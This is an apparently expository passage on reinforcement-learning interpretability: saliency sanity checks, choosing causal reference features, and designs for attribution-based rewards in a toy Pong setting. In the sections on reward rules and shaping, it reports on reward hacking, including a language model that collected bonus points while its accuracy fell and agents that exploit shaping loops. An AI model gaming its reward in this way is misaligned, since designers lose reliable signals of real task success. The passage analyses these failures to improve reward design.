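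Some popular methods did badly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, reports that Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly depended on the network's weights or training data. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It produces crisp, convincing outlines of objects, but an edge detector would draw similar outlines without using the network at all.

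*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicated that verdict by showing that the test's result depends on the images. The researchers built tasks in which each image contains several objects, such as a digit and a shape, but only one determines the label. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced clearly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. In ordinary photographs, a single object may dominate, so trained and untrained networks can yield similar maps for reasons that have little to do with the method.

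*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomised. For integrated gradients on an image classifier called Inception, the rank correlation between the original maps and the new ones fell almost to zero as soon as the researchers randomised the last layer. The researchers suggest that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a changed map may partly reflect noise. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a transformer called HiT, the maps changed a great deal, but the Pearson correlation was higher than the rank correlation.

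Passing the check shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. In the Pong example with conditional filling, the ball's share of the credit fails the check because it stays at one half even for a random network. This failure is informative because it shows that the share doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

*Deletion and insertion tests* check the ranking of features. In a deletion test, the researcher removes features in order, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output for the chosen action drops quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. The results of both tests depend on how missing features are filled in. In the Pong example,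 deleting the opponent and filling in its position independently of the other features changes the average output from 1 to 0. If the fill-in value comes from a real state that matches the remaining features, the ball reveals the opponent's position and the output doesn't change.

Engelhardt and colleagues ran a related test that measured the effect on the return. They calculated each feature's importance as its average absolute SHAP value, scaled so that actions with different ranges were comparable. Then they hid one feature at a time from the trained agent by fixing it at its average value, and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If SHAP importance reflects how much the agent needs a feature, hiding more important features should lower the return more, so the correlation between importance and return should be close to −1.

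| Environment | Input features | Correlation between importance and return when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The relationship is strong in the two simplest environments and loose in the next three. It disappears in Hopper, a one-legged robot, where hiding any of the 11 features ruined the agent's performance, whether or not SHAP rated that feature as important. New agents trained without one of the features usually did much better. Most had returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the full agent. The task therefore doesn't require most of these features individually, but the original agent had come to depend on all of them.

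SHAP values measure how far a feature moves the agent's actions from their average, and a small movement can be all that keeps a robot upright. When hiding a supposedly unimportant feature led to a very low return, the videos showed the robot falling over or entering a state that ended the episode. The SHAP values aren't necessarily wrong in such cases, because they explain the agent's behaviour rather than its outcomes. This distinction matters if a designer plans to penalise an agent for using inputs that look unimportant.

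Swimmer had the best correlation, but average returns could be misleading even there. Without the angle of its front tip, the agent had to guess which side the tip was on. It swam well if it guessed right and came to a standstill if it guessed wrong, so almost no episode had a return near the average. Across the environments, hiding several features together often caused a complete breakdown even when hiding each one alone had done little harm. The agent may therefore need a low-scoring feature when another one is missing.

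## Deciding which inputs a decision should rest on

Even a perfectly accurate attribution only describes which inputs a model used. If an attribution gives the opponent's paddle all the credit for a move in Pong, it doesn't show whether the agent should have watched the ball instead. To turn attributions into a reward, a designer also needs *reference features*, the inputs that a decision should rest on, given as a list, a mask or a box on an image. Papers often call these inputs "causal", but the word's meaning varies between papers.

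### Three meanings of "causal"

Some papers call an input causal if it changed what the agent did. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the word for the link between a sequence of images and the agent's decisions. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) draws a graph with arrows from the parts of the robot's observation to the robot's actions. In this sense, the opponent's paddle is causal for any agent that responds to it.

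Other papers examine whether an input affects the return. The opponent's paddle does, because it can block a shot whether or not the agent looks at it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) addresses the narrower question of which variables an agent has an incentive to respond to. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), which covers the same idea, a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would act differently under some forced change to it.

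Suppose the opponent follows the ball perfectly and the agent only has to reach the ball. Forcing the ball to a new height changes the move of every optimal policy, even one that uses only the opponent's position, because the opponent follows the ball. Forcing the opponent to a new height doesn't change the move of a policy that uses only the ball's position. Only the ball therefore has a response incentive. This is the right answer, but reaching it requires knowing that the opponent follows the ball and not the reverse. The test also can't detect the faulty agent, because that agent does respond to the ball through the opponent's paddle.

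Under the third meaning, the input would still matter after the correlation broke. This is the meaning a designer needs, and the term *causal feature* refers to it. de Haan and colleagues express it with the operation do(X), which sets a variable X by hand and removes every influence that normally determines it. If someone switches the brake light on by hand, the expert driver doesn't brake, so the light isn't a cause of braking.

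| Question about the agent that watches the opponent | Ball's height | Opponent's height |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read it to choose its move? | No | Yes |
| Does it affect the return? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it still matter for reaching the ball if the correlation broke? | Yes | No |

### Expert lists and human masks

When the input is a few named quantities, an expert can list the relevant ones. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a correct list helps, using CartPole, a simulation in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Four numbers describe the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight more that revealed the best action during training but were only noise in the test.

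| Version | Agent with all 12 numbers, training → test | Agent with the 4 listed numbers, training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 416 → 15 | 500 → 500 |
| Longer pole | 460 → 23 | 487 → 487 |
| Heavier pole | 490 → 14 | 346 → 347 |

The list kept the change from affecting the agent, although with the heavier pole it lowered the training score by 144 points. The researchers knew what to put on the list because they had added the misleading numbers themselves. A designer who can delete the wrong inputs, as here, does not need an attribution reward unless the agent needs those inputs at other moments.

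An expert's list of relevant inputs depends on the task and on what the expert suspects. Delfosse and colleagues note that colours are irrelevant in Pong but distinguish vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones in Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong, many people would list the ball and both paddles, and the faulty agent would have passed a check against that list.

For images, people can mark the relevant regions. In *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024), an annotator clicks on the parts of an image that matter for a robot's task, such as a drawer handle and the robot's gripper, and software spreads each click into a blurred spot. For each task with a real robot arm, 10 annotated frames were enough to train a network to mark the rest. An off-the-shelf network, trained on 10,553 images to find eye-catching objects, consistently outlined the robot arm but missed the drawer handle.

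Human masks may still be incomplete. On four simulated tasks, a policy that saw the plain image succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 36% for one that saw only the marked regions. Adding a map of those regions to the full image as an extra channel raised the rate to 58%. Liang and colleagues suggest that masked images look too similar for the network to tell apart, but the masks may also have hidden something useful. The drop from 46% to 36% is only weak evidence, since there were three training runs per setting and a spread of about 10 percentage points. The possibility still matters because an attribution reward penalises the agent for using anything the annotator forgot to mark.

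On the real arm, adding the map raised the number of successes from 14 to 27 out of 40. This shows that the annotations contained useful information, but it doesn't show that the policies relied on the marked regions. Drawing a box around an object takes less work than drawing a mask, and Saliency-R1, a training method for vision-language models, uses boxes as its reference. But a box also includes whatever lies beside or behind the object.

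### Learning the features from data

A program could try to work out the causes from recorded behaviour, but de Haan and colleagues point out that this is impossible in general without further assumptions. Records of an agent's own behaviour are especially risky because its policy can create spurious correlations by influencing what the agent observes, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls *policy confounding*. For example, an agent that always takes the same route may learn to turn after 12 steps instead of at the corner. Both rules fit its records perfectly until something delays it. *Breaking Habits* (2025) contrasts this with the usual problem in imitation learning, where the agent doesn't help create the correlation.

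Da Costa Cunha and colleagues also trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then used its gradients to rank the inputs. The predictions were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.997, and the pole's angle and position ranked above irrelevant inputs. But the gradients measure influence on the next state, not on which action is best. A cloud drifting across the background would score highly because its current position largely determines its next one. A network can also predict accurately while relying on the wrong inputs. In records of normal Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height almost as well as the ball itself does.

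### Intervention tests and ReCCoVER

Interventions can separate the effects of inputs that always occur together in the records. If an expert is available, an algorithm by de Haan and colleagues can do this by running policies that use different subsets of the inputs, finding the states where their actions differ most, and asking the expert what to do there. It then favours the subset whose policy best matches the answers. The algorithm needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method of learning from an expert's corrections.

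Without an expert, the designer can change the environment and see how the agent's score changes. Blüml and colleagues do this by editing the game console's memory. To make the Pong opponent stand still, their program reads the ball's horizontal speed and, while the ball is moving towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. They have built more than 224 variations of 33 games, and most of the variations should be no harder for a person than the original game. This matters because a lower score on a harder game might only reflect the difficulty.

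*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) addresses the difficulty problem differently, by comparing the agent with policies that have seen fewer features. It first collects critical states, where the expected return V(s) is at least as high as in any state the agent can reach in one step. These tend to come just before a reward. Like de Haan and colleagues, Gajcin and Dusparic train one network to play with various subsets of the features.

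The program then changes one feature at a time in each critical state. It keeps a change only if the resulting state has a novelty above 0.9. Novelty is 1/√n for a state the agent has visited n times and 1 for a state it has never visited. Two visits reduce it to 0.71, so only states the agent has visited once or never remain. The original agent and the subset policies then play on from each of these states for a few steps. If the original agent does badly and a subset policy does much better, the program flags a spurious correlation and proposes that policy's subset as the reference. If every policy fails, the change may have made the task impossible.

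Gajcin and Dusparic first tried this on a taxi that picks up a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drives them to their destination. They added a description of the passenger that correlated with the destination. They then scrambled the destination during training to produce a faulty agent that had to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible destination, all at the moment of drop-off. The policy that did better received the destination but not the description. ReCCoVER flagged no pick-up states, which makes sense because the destination doesn't matter there.

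In the second task, the agent drives behind another car towards a traffic light. The faulty agent ignored the light and copied the car in front. ReCCoVER flagged the case where the light is red but the car in front drives on. A policy without access to the other car's current action stopped correctly. But the agent needs that information in other situations to avoid a collision, so the researchers trained a repaired agent to ignore it only at a red light. ReCCoVER found no fault in either repaired agent.

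These results show that the procedure can find a fault the researchers planted, but not that it would find an unknown one. The researchers tried only four of the 32 possible subsets in the taxi task and three of the 64 in the traffic task, and they chose by hand the states where each subset should apply. The repaired driver also trained with a car that sometimes ran red lights, so the varied training may have helped as much as the choice of features. Critical states can also leave out dangerous moments. Just before a narrow escape, the safe next state may have a higher value than the current one, so the current one doesn't count as critical.

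### Matching the reward instead of the action

ReCCoVER evaluates features by the reward a policy earns with them. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that explanations of an agent should do the same. Most methods identify the parts of an image that the agent needs to repeat its exact action. But if a car avoids a collision equally well by steering left by 0.12 or 0.15, the explanation doesn't need features that only determine which of the two it picks. The same action can also serve opposite purposes. An agent may move right to catch one ball or to dodge another, and a method that considers only the action gives the same explanation for both.

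Their method trains a network to draw a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask multiplies the image s, and the unchanged policy π acts on the result. Training maximises

−D( R(s, π(s)), R(s, π(m·s)) ) − α‖m‖₁

where R is the reward, D is the distance between the two rewards, and the last term penalises large masks. The mask should therefore keep only what the policy needs to earn the same reward.

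Yang and colleagues tested this in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent earns reward for speed and for staying on the right side of the lane. Matching actions highlighted the left white line, the middle yellow line and the right white line. Matching rewards mostly highlighted the right white line. The researchers then removed each line and measured the return over 100 random seeds. Removing the right line lowered the return sharply, removing the left line lowered it slightly, and removing the yellow line made little difference.

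This supports their claim that the agent didn't need the yellow line to earn its reward. They also retrained the agent on roads without a yellow line and found that the attributions for matching actions still highlighted the line when it was present. They take this as proof that the highlighting was irrelevant, since the agent had never learned to use the line. But this isn't proof, because a network can react to something that was absent from its training. The line may have changed the steering without affecting the reward, and if so, the highlighting correctly explained the action.

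The method has a more basic problem when used to choose reference features. The masked input passes through a fixed policy, so the mask shows what that policy relies on, not what a good policy should use. With the faulty Pong agent, hiding the ball would barely affect the reward but hiding the opponent would reduce it sharply, so the mask would keep the opponent. The number of steps over which rewards are compared also matters. Most single moves in Pong earn no immediate reward, so for those moves an empty mask would match the next reward perfectly. Yang and colleagues offer a version that compares rewards over several steps, which in Pong would have to extend to the next point.

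Even the white line on the right is an uncertain choice. It is sufficient in Duckietown because the lane always has the same width, so the line's position reveals where the other lines are. On roads of varying width, the yellow line could matter a great deal. Reward is a good guide to which inputs should matter only if the designer measures it after removing such regularities, and with policies that are free to learn from other inputs. The designer should still look at the action to find out which inputs affected the decision. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that matching actions helps people predict what an agent will do, and they suggest using both approaches.

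### When a fixed list fails

The traffic task shows that the right features can change from one moment to the next. Gajcin and Dusparic also give a medical example. Arm pain shouldn't affect the treatment of a patient who is known to be having a heart attack, but it matters if the patient has an arm injury. A single list would have to either allow or forbid arm pain for every patient. The reference therefore has to depend on the state, which gives the designer more work and more chances to get it wrong.

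Useful context can also look like a spurious feature. In the *CIVIL* example of the cup beside the bowl, the bowl is good evidence of where to look while the cup is hidden. Once the cup is visible, the robot should use the cup's position instead. A list of relevant inputs that leaves out the bowl would penalise the robot for using it to search for the hidden cup.

A permitted feature can also carry information about a forbidden one. Suppose an agent sees a forbidden signal at the start of a corridor and walks along the left or right wall depending on the signal's colour. At the far end, it chooses a door based on its own position, which is a permitted feature. An attribution for that last decision would credit only the agent's position, although the signal determined the choice. This is policy confounding again, and checking each decision separately won't reveal it. A designer would have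 to change the signal and follow the effect through the whole episode.

In Pong, an agent shouldn't use the opponent's position to work out where the ball is, at least while the ball is visible. When the ball flickers out of a frame, the opponent's position is a useful hint, but the earlier frames in the agent's input are a safer source. The agent does have good reason to use the opponent's position when deciding where to aim, because the angle of a shot depends on where the ball hits the paddle. Both decisions use the same up and down moves, so a list that allows or forbids the opponent as an input can't separate them. The designer can separate them by moving the opponent without changing the ball's path. A good agent may then shift its paddle by a few pixels to change the angle, but it should still reach the ball.

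## Turning attributions into a reward

A designer who has attributions and a list of reference features can combine them into one number, the *overlap score* A. It is the share of the total attribution that falls on the reference features:

A = (sum of |φᵢ| over the reference features) / (sum of |φᵢ| over all features)

Suppose the reference features in Pong are the ball and the agent's paddle. A move with attributions of 0.5 for the ball, −0.4 for the agent's paddle and 0.1 for the opponent's paddle has an overlap score of 0.9. A move with attributions of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 has a score of 0.3. The formula uses absolute values because a feature that counts against the chosen action still influenced the decision. Without absolute values, the 0.5 and the −0.4 would nearly cancel.

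The score also depends on how much of the input the reference features cover. If the attribution falls evenly on every pixel of an 84 by 84 image, a box around half the screen gets 0.5, while a 3 by 3 patch around the ball gets about 0.001. A score of 0.3 would be poor for the box and excellent for the patch, so it helps to measure an untrained network's score before deciding what counts as high. When the total attribution is close to zero, as with the Ms. Pac-Man agent that always chose the same action, it is safer to leave out the attribution reward.

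### Four kinds of decision

| | Right reasons (high A) | Wrong reasons (low A) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | Meets the ball by watching the ball | Meets the ball by watching the opponent |
| Incorrect action | Watches the ball but misses it | Watches the opponent and misses the ball |

The reward should be highest for a correct action taken for the right reasons, lower for a correct action taken for the wrong reasons (a *lucky action*), and lowest for an incorrect action taken for the wrong reasons. How much less a lucky action should earn depends on how likely the correlation behind it is to break later. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on shortcuts that language models take in science tests, recommends penalising the process as well as the outcome. It conjectures that models learn to guess and verify because a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model derived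 the answer or found it by searching, but it doesn't test this by training a model.

People disagree more about an incorrect action taken for the right reasons. Some treat it as a *near miss* that deserves partial credit. An agent that watches the ball but reacts slightly too late needs only a small correction, which the ordinary task reward will supply because the agent loses points until it improves. Tu, Li and Wen (2026) make a similar complaint in *H²R* about training language models on mathematics, where a derivation that fails only at the last step may receive no reward.

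I think it should be treated as a plain error, because attributions measure which inputs mattered, not whether the agent used them well. An agent that always moves away from the ball relies on it as heavily as one that always moves towards it, and both can have an overlap score of 1. If a designer wants to reward near misses, the distance between the paddle and the ball is a better measure than the overlap score.

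### Adding the two rewards

The simplest rule adds an attribution reward to the task reward:

R = task reward + L(A − T)

L sets how much the reasons count, and T is the overlap score above which they add to the reward instead of reducing it. Suppose the task reward is 1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one, and A is 0.9 for right reasons and 0.3 for wrong ones.

With L = 0.5 and T = 0.5, a correct action for the right reasons earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the lucky action earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The incorrect actions earn −0.8 with right reasons and −1.1 with wrong ones. The lucky action still earns three quarters of the highest reward.

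Raising L alone doesn't solve this. With T = 0.5, the lucky action earns 1 − 0.2L, which is negative only if L is above 5. But the near miss earns −1 + 0.4L, which is already positive when L is above 2.5. With L = 6, the agent would lose 0.2 for a lucky hit and gain 1.4 for watching the ball and missing it.

Raising T as well works better. With T = 0.8 and L = 3, the four rewards are 1.3 for a correct action with right reasons, −0.5 for a lucky action, −0.7 for a near miss and −2.5 for an incorrect action with wrong reasons. A designer can make the lucky action's reward negative without making the near miss's positive only if T is above 0.6, the midpoint of the overlap scores 0.3 and 0.9. If L(1 − T) is below 1, no incorrect action earns a positive reward, however high its overlap score.

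The signs of these rewards matter less than they appear to. A policy-gradient update uses the difference between the return and the baseline b, and changing T shifts all four rewards by the same amount. If each episode has a single decision, an accurate baseline shifts by that amount too, so T = 0.5 and T = 0.8 give the same updates, and only the gaps between rewards matter. A correct action earns 2 more than an incorrect one with the same reasons, and right reasons earn 0.6L more than wrong ones with the same action. Once L exceeds about 3.3, a near miss earns more than a lucky action for any T. The sign does matter if the agent can decline to act and receive zero, because declining is then better than a lucky action with a negative reward.

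*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models, describes a model that learned to collect an additive reward's points for desirable behaviour without getting more answers right. At step 1,302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. It argues that changing the weights would only move the problem, because each component adds to the reward independently of the others. The Pong numbers partly support this. With L = 3, an agent that keeps missing the ball can gain 1.8 by improving its overlap score, almost as much as the 2 it would gain by hitting the ball. A smaller L weakens this incentive but still gives the lucky action a high reward.

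### Gating, multiplication and a fixed table

The remedy in *What Broke & Why* is *gating*, which counts the extra components only when the answer is correct. Applied to attributions, the rule is

R = 1 + L(A − T) if the action is correct, and R = −1 if it is not

With L = 3 and T = 0.8, the correct actions again earn 1.3 and −0.5, but both incorrect actions earn −1, so good attributions no longer increase the agent's reward when it misses the ball.

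Gating has a risk that the additive rule doesn't. If L rises to 5, the lucky action earns −1.5, which is worse than the −1 for an error. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use the ball would then get more reward by missing. Under the additive rule, an error with the same wrong reasons always earns 2 less than the lucky action. With gating, the designer has to keep the largest possible deduction, LT, below 2.

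Several methods for training language models use gates, though they score the written reasoning or its steps instead of attributions. In the method of Tu and colleagues, a second language model gives the reasoning a score p from 1 to 5, and the reward is

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is not

A correct answer with the worst possible reasoning therefore still receives 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. The gate prevents the model from being rewarded for wrong answers, but it barely penalises lucky correct ones. Tu and colleagues also give no reward for the nearly correct derivations they complain about. They help the model reach the answer by giving it solutions to earlier parts of the problem during training.

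They compared this gate with a softer one that gives wrong answers some credit, and with a plain weighted sum. Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with the soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. Of the data set's 151 problems, 105 were for training, so these percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 of the remaining 46. A difference of two or three problems is weak evidence. The reasoning scores are more informative. Without a gate, 34.2% of the incorrect answers scored at least 3 for reasoning, so a plain sum would often have rewarded convincing but wrong arguments.

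*StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, uses a stronger contrast. Its reward is

0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

where "steps" measures agreement with reference reasoning and "consistency" checks that the last step matches the stated answer. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a well-formatted correct answer earns 0.35 with no matching steps and about 1.21 with perfect ones. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10.

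A gated score can also keep a model learning once most of its answers are correct. *ReCode* (2025), which trains models to write code, counts its reasoning score only if the program passes its tests. Its learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. If all of them pass, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for each and the model learns nothing from comparing them, but their reasoning scores can still differ. An attribution reward could likewise keep a Pong agent learning when it already wins.

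*Multiplying* the task reward by A fails when the task reward can be negative. With R = task reward × A, a correct action earns 0.9 with right reasons and 0.3 with wrong ones, while an incorrect action earns −0.9 with right reasons and −0.3 with wrong ones. The agent therefore loses more for missing the ball while watching it than for missing it while watching the opponent. If incorrect actions have a task reward of 0 instead of −1, the problem disappears and the rule becomes a kind of gate, where attributions affect the reward only when the action is correct. A designer could also multiply losses by 1 − A, which would give an incorrect action −0.1 with right reasons and −0.7 with wrong ones. In every version, a correct action with wrong reasons still earns a positive reward.

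A *fixed table* lets the designer choose all four rewards directly. The program compares A with a threshold, such as 0.6, and looks up the reward. This makes the designer's priorities explicit, but a small measurement error can change the reward a lot. If the true overlap score is 0.65 and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of estimates fall below 0.6. The agent also gains nothing by improving its score from 0.3 to 0.5.

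| Rule | Correct, right reasons | Correct, wrong reasons | Incorrect, right reasons | Incorrect, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Additive, L = 0.5, T = 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Additive, L = 6, T = 0.5 | 3.4 | −0.2 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| Additive, L = 3, T = 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| Gated, L = 3, T = 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Multiplicative | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
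| Fixed table (one possible choice) | 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1 |

### Potential-based shaping

Adding a reward to guide learning, known as *reward shaping*, can change which policy is best. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that they had rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

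In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal gives an extra 3, a step forward yields 2 and a step back yields −1. The agent gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so it can collect unlimited reward without reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

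F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each position before the goal. A step forward then earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3, so going forward and back costs 2, as it did before the shaping.

The method works because the potentials cancel over an episode. Each intermediate state adds its potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. After N steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

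γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it. The optimal Q-value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping leads to the same updates as giving the agent different initial Q-values, which can help it learn faster.

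### Why an attribution reward lacks this guarantee

An attribution reward doesn't have this form, and the full guarantee would defeat its purpose. In the toy version of Pong, the policy that relies on the ball and the policy that relies on the opponent are both optimal. A reward that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged would leave both optimal. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, split the guarantee into two conditions, that optimal actions stay optimal and that worse actions stay worse. An attribution reward should satisfy the second condition. It also has to favour one of two policies that choose the same actions, and a condition on actions can't express that preference.

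The theorem also assumes that the added reward depends only on the states and the action, but the overlap score depends on the network's weights θ too. Under the additive rule with L = 3 and T = 0.8, the same correct move in the same state can receive 1.3 with one set of weights and −0.5 with another.

Using the overlap score as the potential doesn't help. If the weights stay fixed during an episode and the potential is zero at the end, the added rewards sum to −A(s₀, θ). For an ordinary potential, this sum would be the same for every policy, but here it depends on the weights. If two networks play identically, the one with the higher overlap score in the first state gets the lower return.

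Potentials that change over time have their own guarantee. The added reward has to use the new potential for the state the agent reaches and the old one for the state it leaves, so that the terms still cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential during training. But in a review of such methods, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns that the result doesn't carry over to the original task when the potential depends on the current policy. It could at most apply to a much larger problem in which the policy is part of the state. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim the guarantee for rewards based on SHAP values, but they attribute the output of a separate reward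 model to spread its score over an answer's tokens.

Other methods preserve the best policy by eventually removing the added reward, but they suit attributions poorly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts an added reward into a form that doesn't change the best policy. In one version, the last step of the episode subtracts all the added reward the agent has collected, so an agent that acted for good reasons would lose its whole attribution bonus. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which Forbes and colleagues also describe, instead reduces the added reward steadily to zero during training. This could work in the toy version of Pong, because later training on the task reward doesn't undo the preference for the ball. If the ball flickers, however, training on the task reward again favours the opponent's paddle.

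When an episode has only one decision and L is below 2, a correct action always earns more than an incorrect one, whatever their overlap scores. The attribution reward then mostly affects which correct action earns the most. But with T between 0 and 1, an L this small can make a lucky action's reward negative only if T is above 0.8, and the baseline may cancel even that penalty.

### A reward that moves as the agent learns

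The overlap score can change whenever training changes the network, even if the agent's actions stay the same. A critic that has learned to predict a reward of −0.5 in some state will underestimate the reward once the agent's attributions there shift to the ball. The critic therefore has to track changes in the attributions as well as in the agent's results. If it adapts too slowly, its baseline is too low, and the update briefly favours whatever actions the agent happens to take.

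Methods that reuse old experience can also penalise a move for reasons the agent no longer has. DQN, for example, stores past moves with their rewards and trains on them again later. A correct move from a time when the agent watched the opponent may carry a reward of −0.5, although the current network would choose the same move because of the ball. Recomputing the attribution with the current weights corrects this, but it requires another calculation every time the program reuses the move, and the learning target still changes as the network changes.

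Bahrpeyma discusses a similar choice for changing potentials. One compromise is to freeze the added reward for a while, train on it, then update it and discard or reweight the old experience. For attributions, a frozen copy of the network would calculate A. The target would be steadier, but the reward would reflect how an older version of the agent made its decisions. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing ways of storing and reusing such rewards. Algorithms that train only on fresh experience avoid the storage problem, though the target for their critics still changes during training.

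The attribution reward also needs to be credited to the decision that the attribution explains. *Explanation-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy 6G RAN Slicing* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy, 2023) adds an attribution reward from the previous training step, calculated over a batch of stored decisions, so an action's reward depends partly on the reasons behind other actions.

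### Scale, cost and noise

In the worked example, every decision has a task reward of 1 or −1, but in real Pong the agent makes many decisions before either side wins a point. Suppose a rally takes 50 decisions and the agent receives L(A − T) for each of them, with L = 3 and T = 0.8. With an overlap score of 0.9, it receives 0.3 per decision, or 15 over the rally, but only 1 for winning the point. It would therefore do better to prolong the rally than to win it, like the bicycle that drove in circles. With an overlap score of 0.3, it loses 75 over the rally and would do better to miss the ball early.

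One solution is to average the overlap score over the rally and pay the attribution reward once, together with the point. This restores the four rewards from the worked example, but the average can be high even when the agent focuses on the wrong object in the decisions that matter. If the agent focuses on the ball in 45 easy decisions and on the opponent in the 5 that determine the point, its average is 0.84, which still earns a bonus. Weighting the decisions by how much the choice of action affects the expected return would help, but this relies on the agent's own Q-values.

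Many training programs automatically rescale rewards to keep their size stable. Bahrpeyma points out that rescaling the combined reward can change the balance between its parts, and suggests monitoring the task reward and the added reward separately. Otherwise, a designer who chose L = 3 might not notice that the actual ratio had become very different.

Gradients take little enough compute to calculate for every decision, but attribution by blurring an Atari image takes 289 extra runs of the network per decision. Attributing only a random 1% of decisions reduces the average to about 2.9 extra runs. To keep the average attribution reward the same, the program must multiply the reward for each sampled decision by 100, which makes learning noisier. It could also attribute more of the decisions just before a point is scored, when the choice of move is more likely to matter.

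Noise in the attributions makes the reward noisy. Under the additive rule with L = 3, an error of 0.1 in the overlap score changes the reward by 0.3. Errors average out over many decisions if they are too high as often as they are too low, but the absolute values in the overlap score create errors that don't. Suppose an agent uses only the ball, which has an attribution of 1, and ignores 99 other features. If estimation error gives each of those features an average absolute attribution of 0.01, their total is 0.99, and the overlap score is about 0.5 instead of 1.

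Halving the errors would take four times as many samples if the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and it would raise the score only to about 0.67. With T = 0.8, an agent with perfect reasons would still lose reward on every decision. The designer can reduce the bias by grouping pixels into objects before calculating the score, or by ignoring attributions that are too small to distinguish from noise. But ignoring small attributions could let an agent rely on a spurious feature undetected, by spreading that reliance over many pixels that each fall below the cut-off.

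## What a reward can change in the agent, and what a loss penalty can

The learning algorithm receives the attribution reward as a single number per decision, however carefully the attributions are measured. This number can enlarge, shrink or reverse a policy-gradient update, but it can't make the update distinguish the ball from the opponent's paddle if the update doesn't already do so.

### One step of learning

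Suppose the toy Pong policy has a weight of 0.2 on the ball and 1.0 on the opponent, and both inputs equal 1. Up is the correct move, and the agent chooses it with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)) = 0.769. The gradients of p are proportional to the weights, so the ball's share of the attribution is 0.2/1.2 = 0.167.

Under the additive rule with L = 3 and T = 2/3, the correct move earns 1 + 3(0.167 − 0.667) = −0.5. With a step size of 0.1 and a baseline of zero, each weight changes by

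0.1 × (−0.5) × (1 − 0.769) = −0.0116

The ball's weight falls to 0.188 and the opponent's to 0.988. The correct move becomes slightly less likely, at 0.764, and the ball's share falls from 0.167 to 0.160. Reducing the agent's reward for relying on the opponent has made it rely on the opponent slightly more, relative to the ball.

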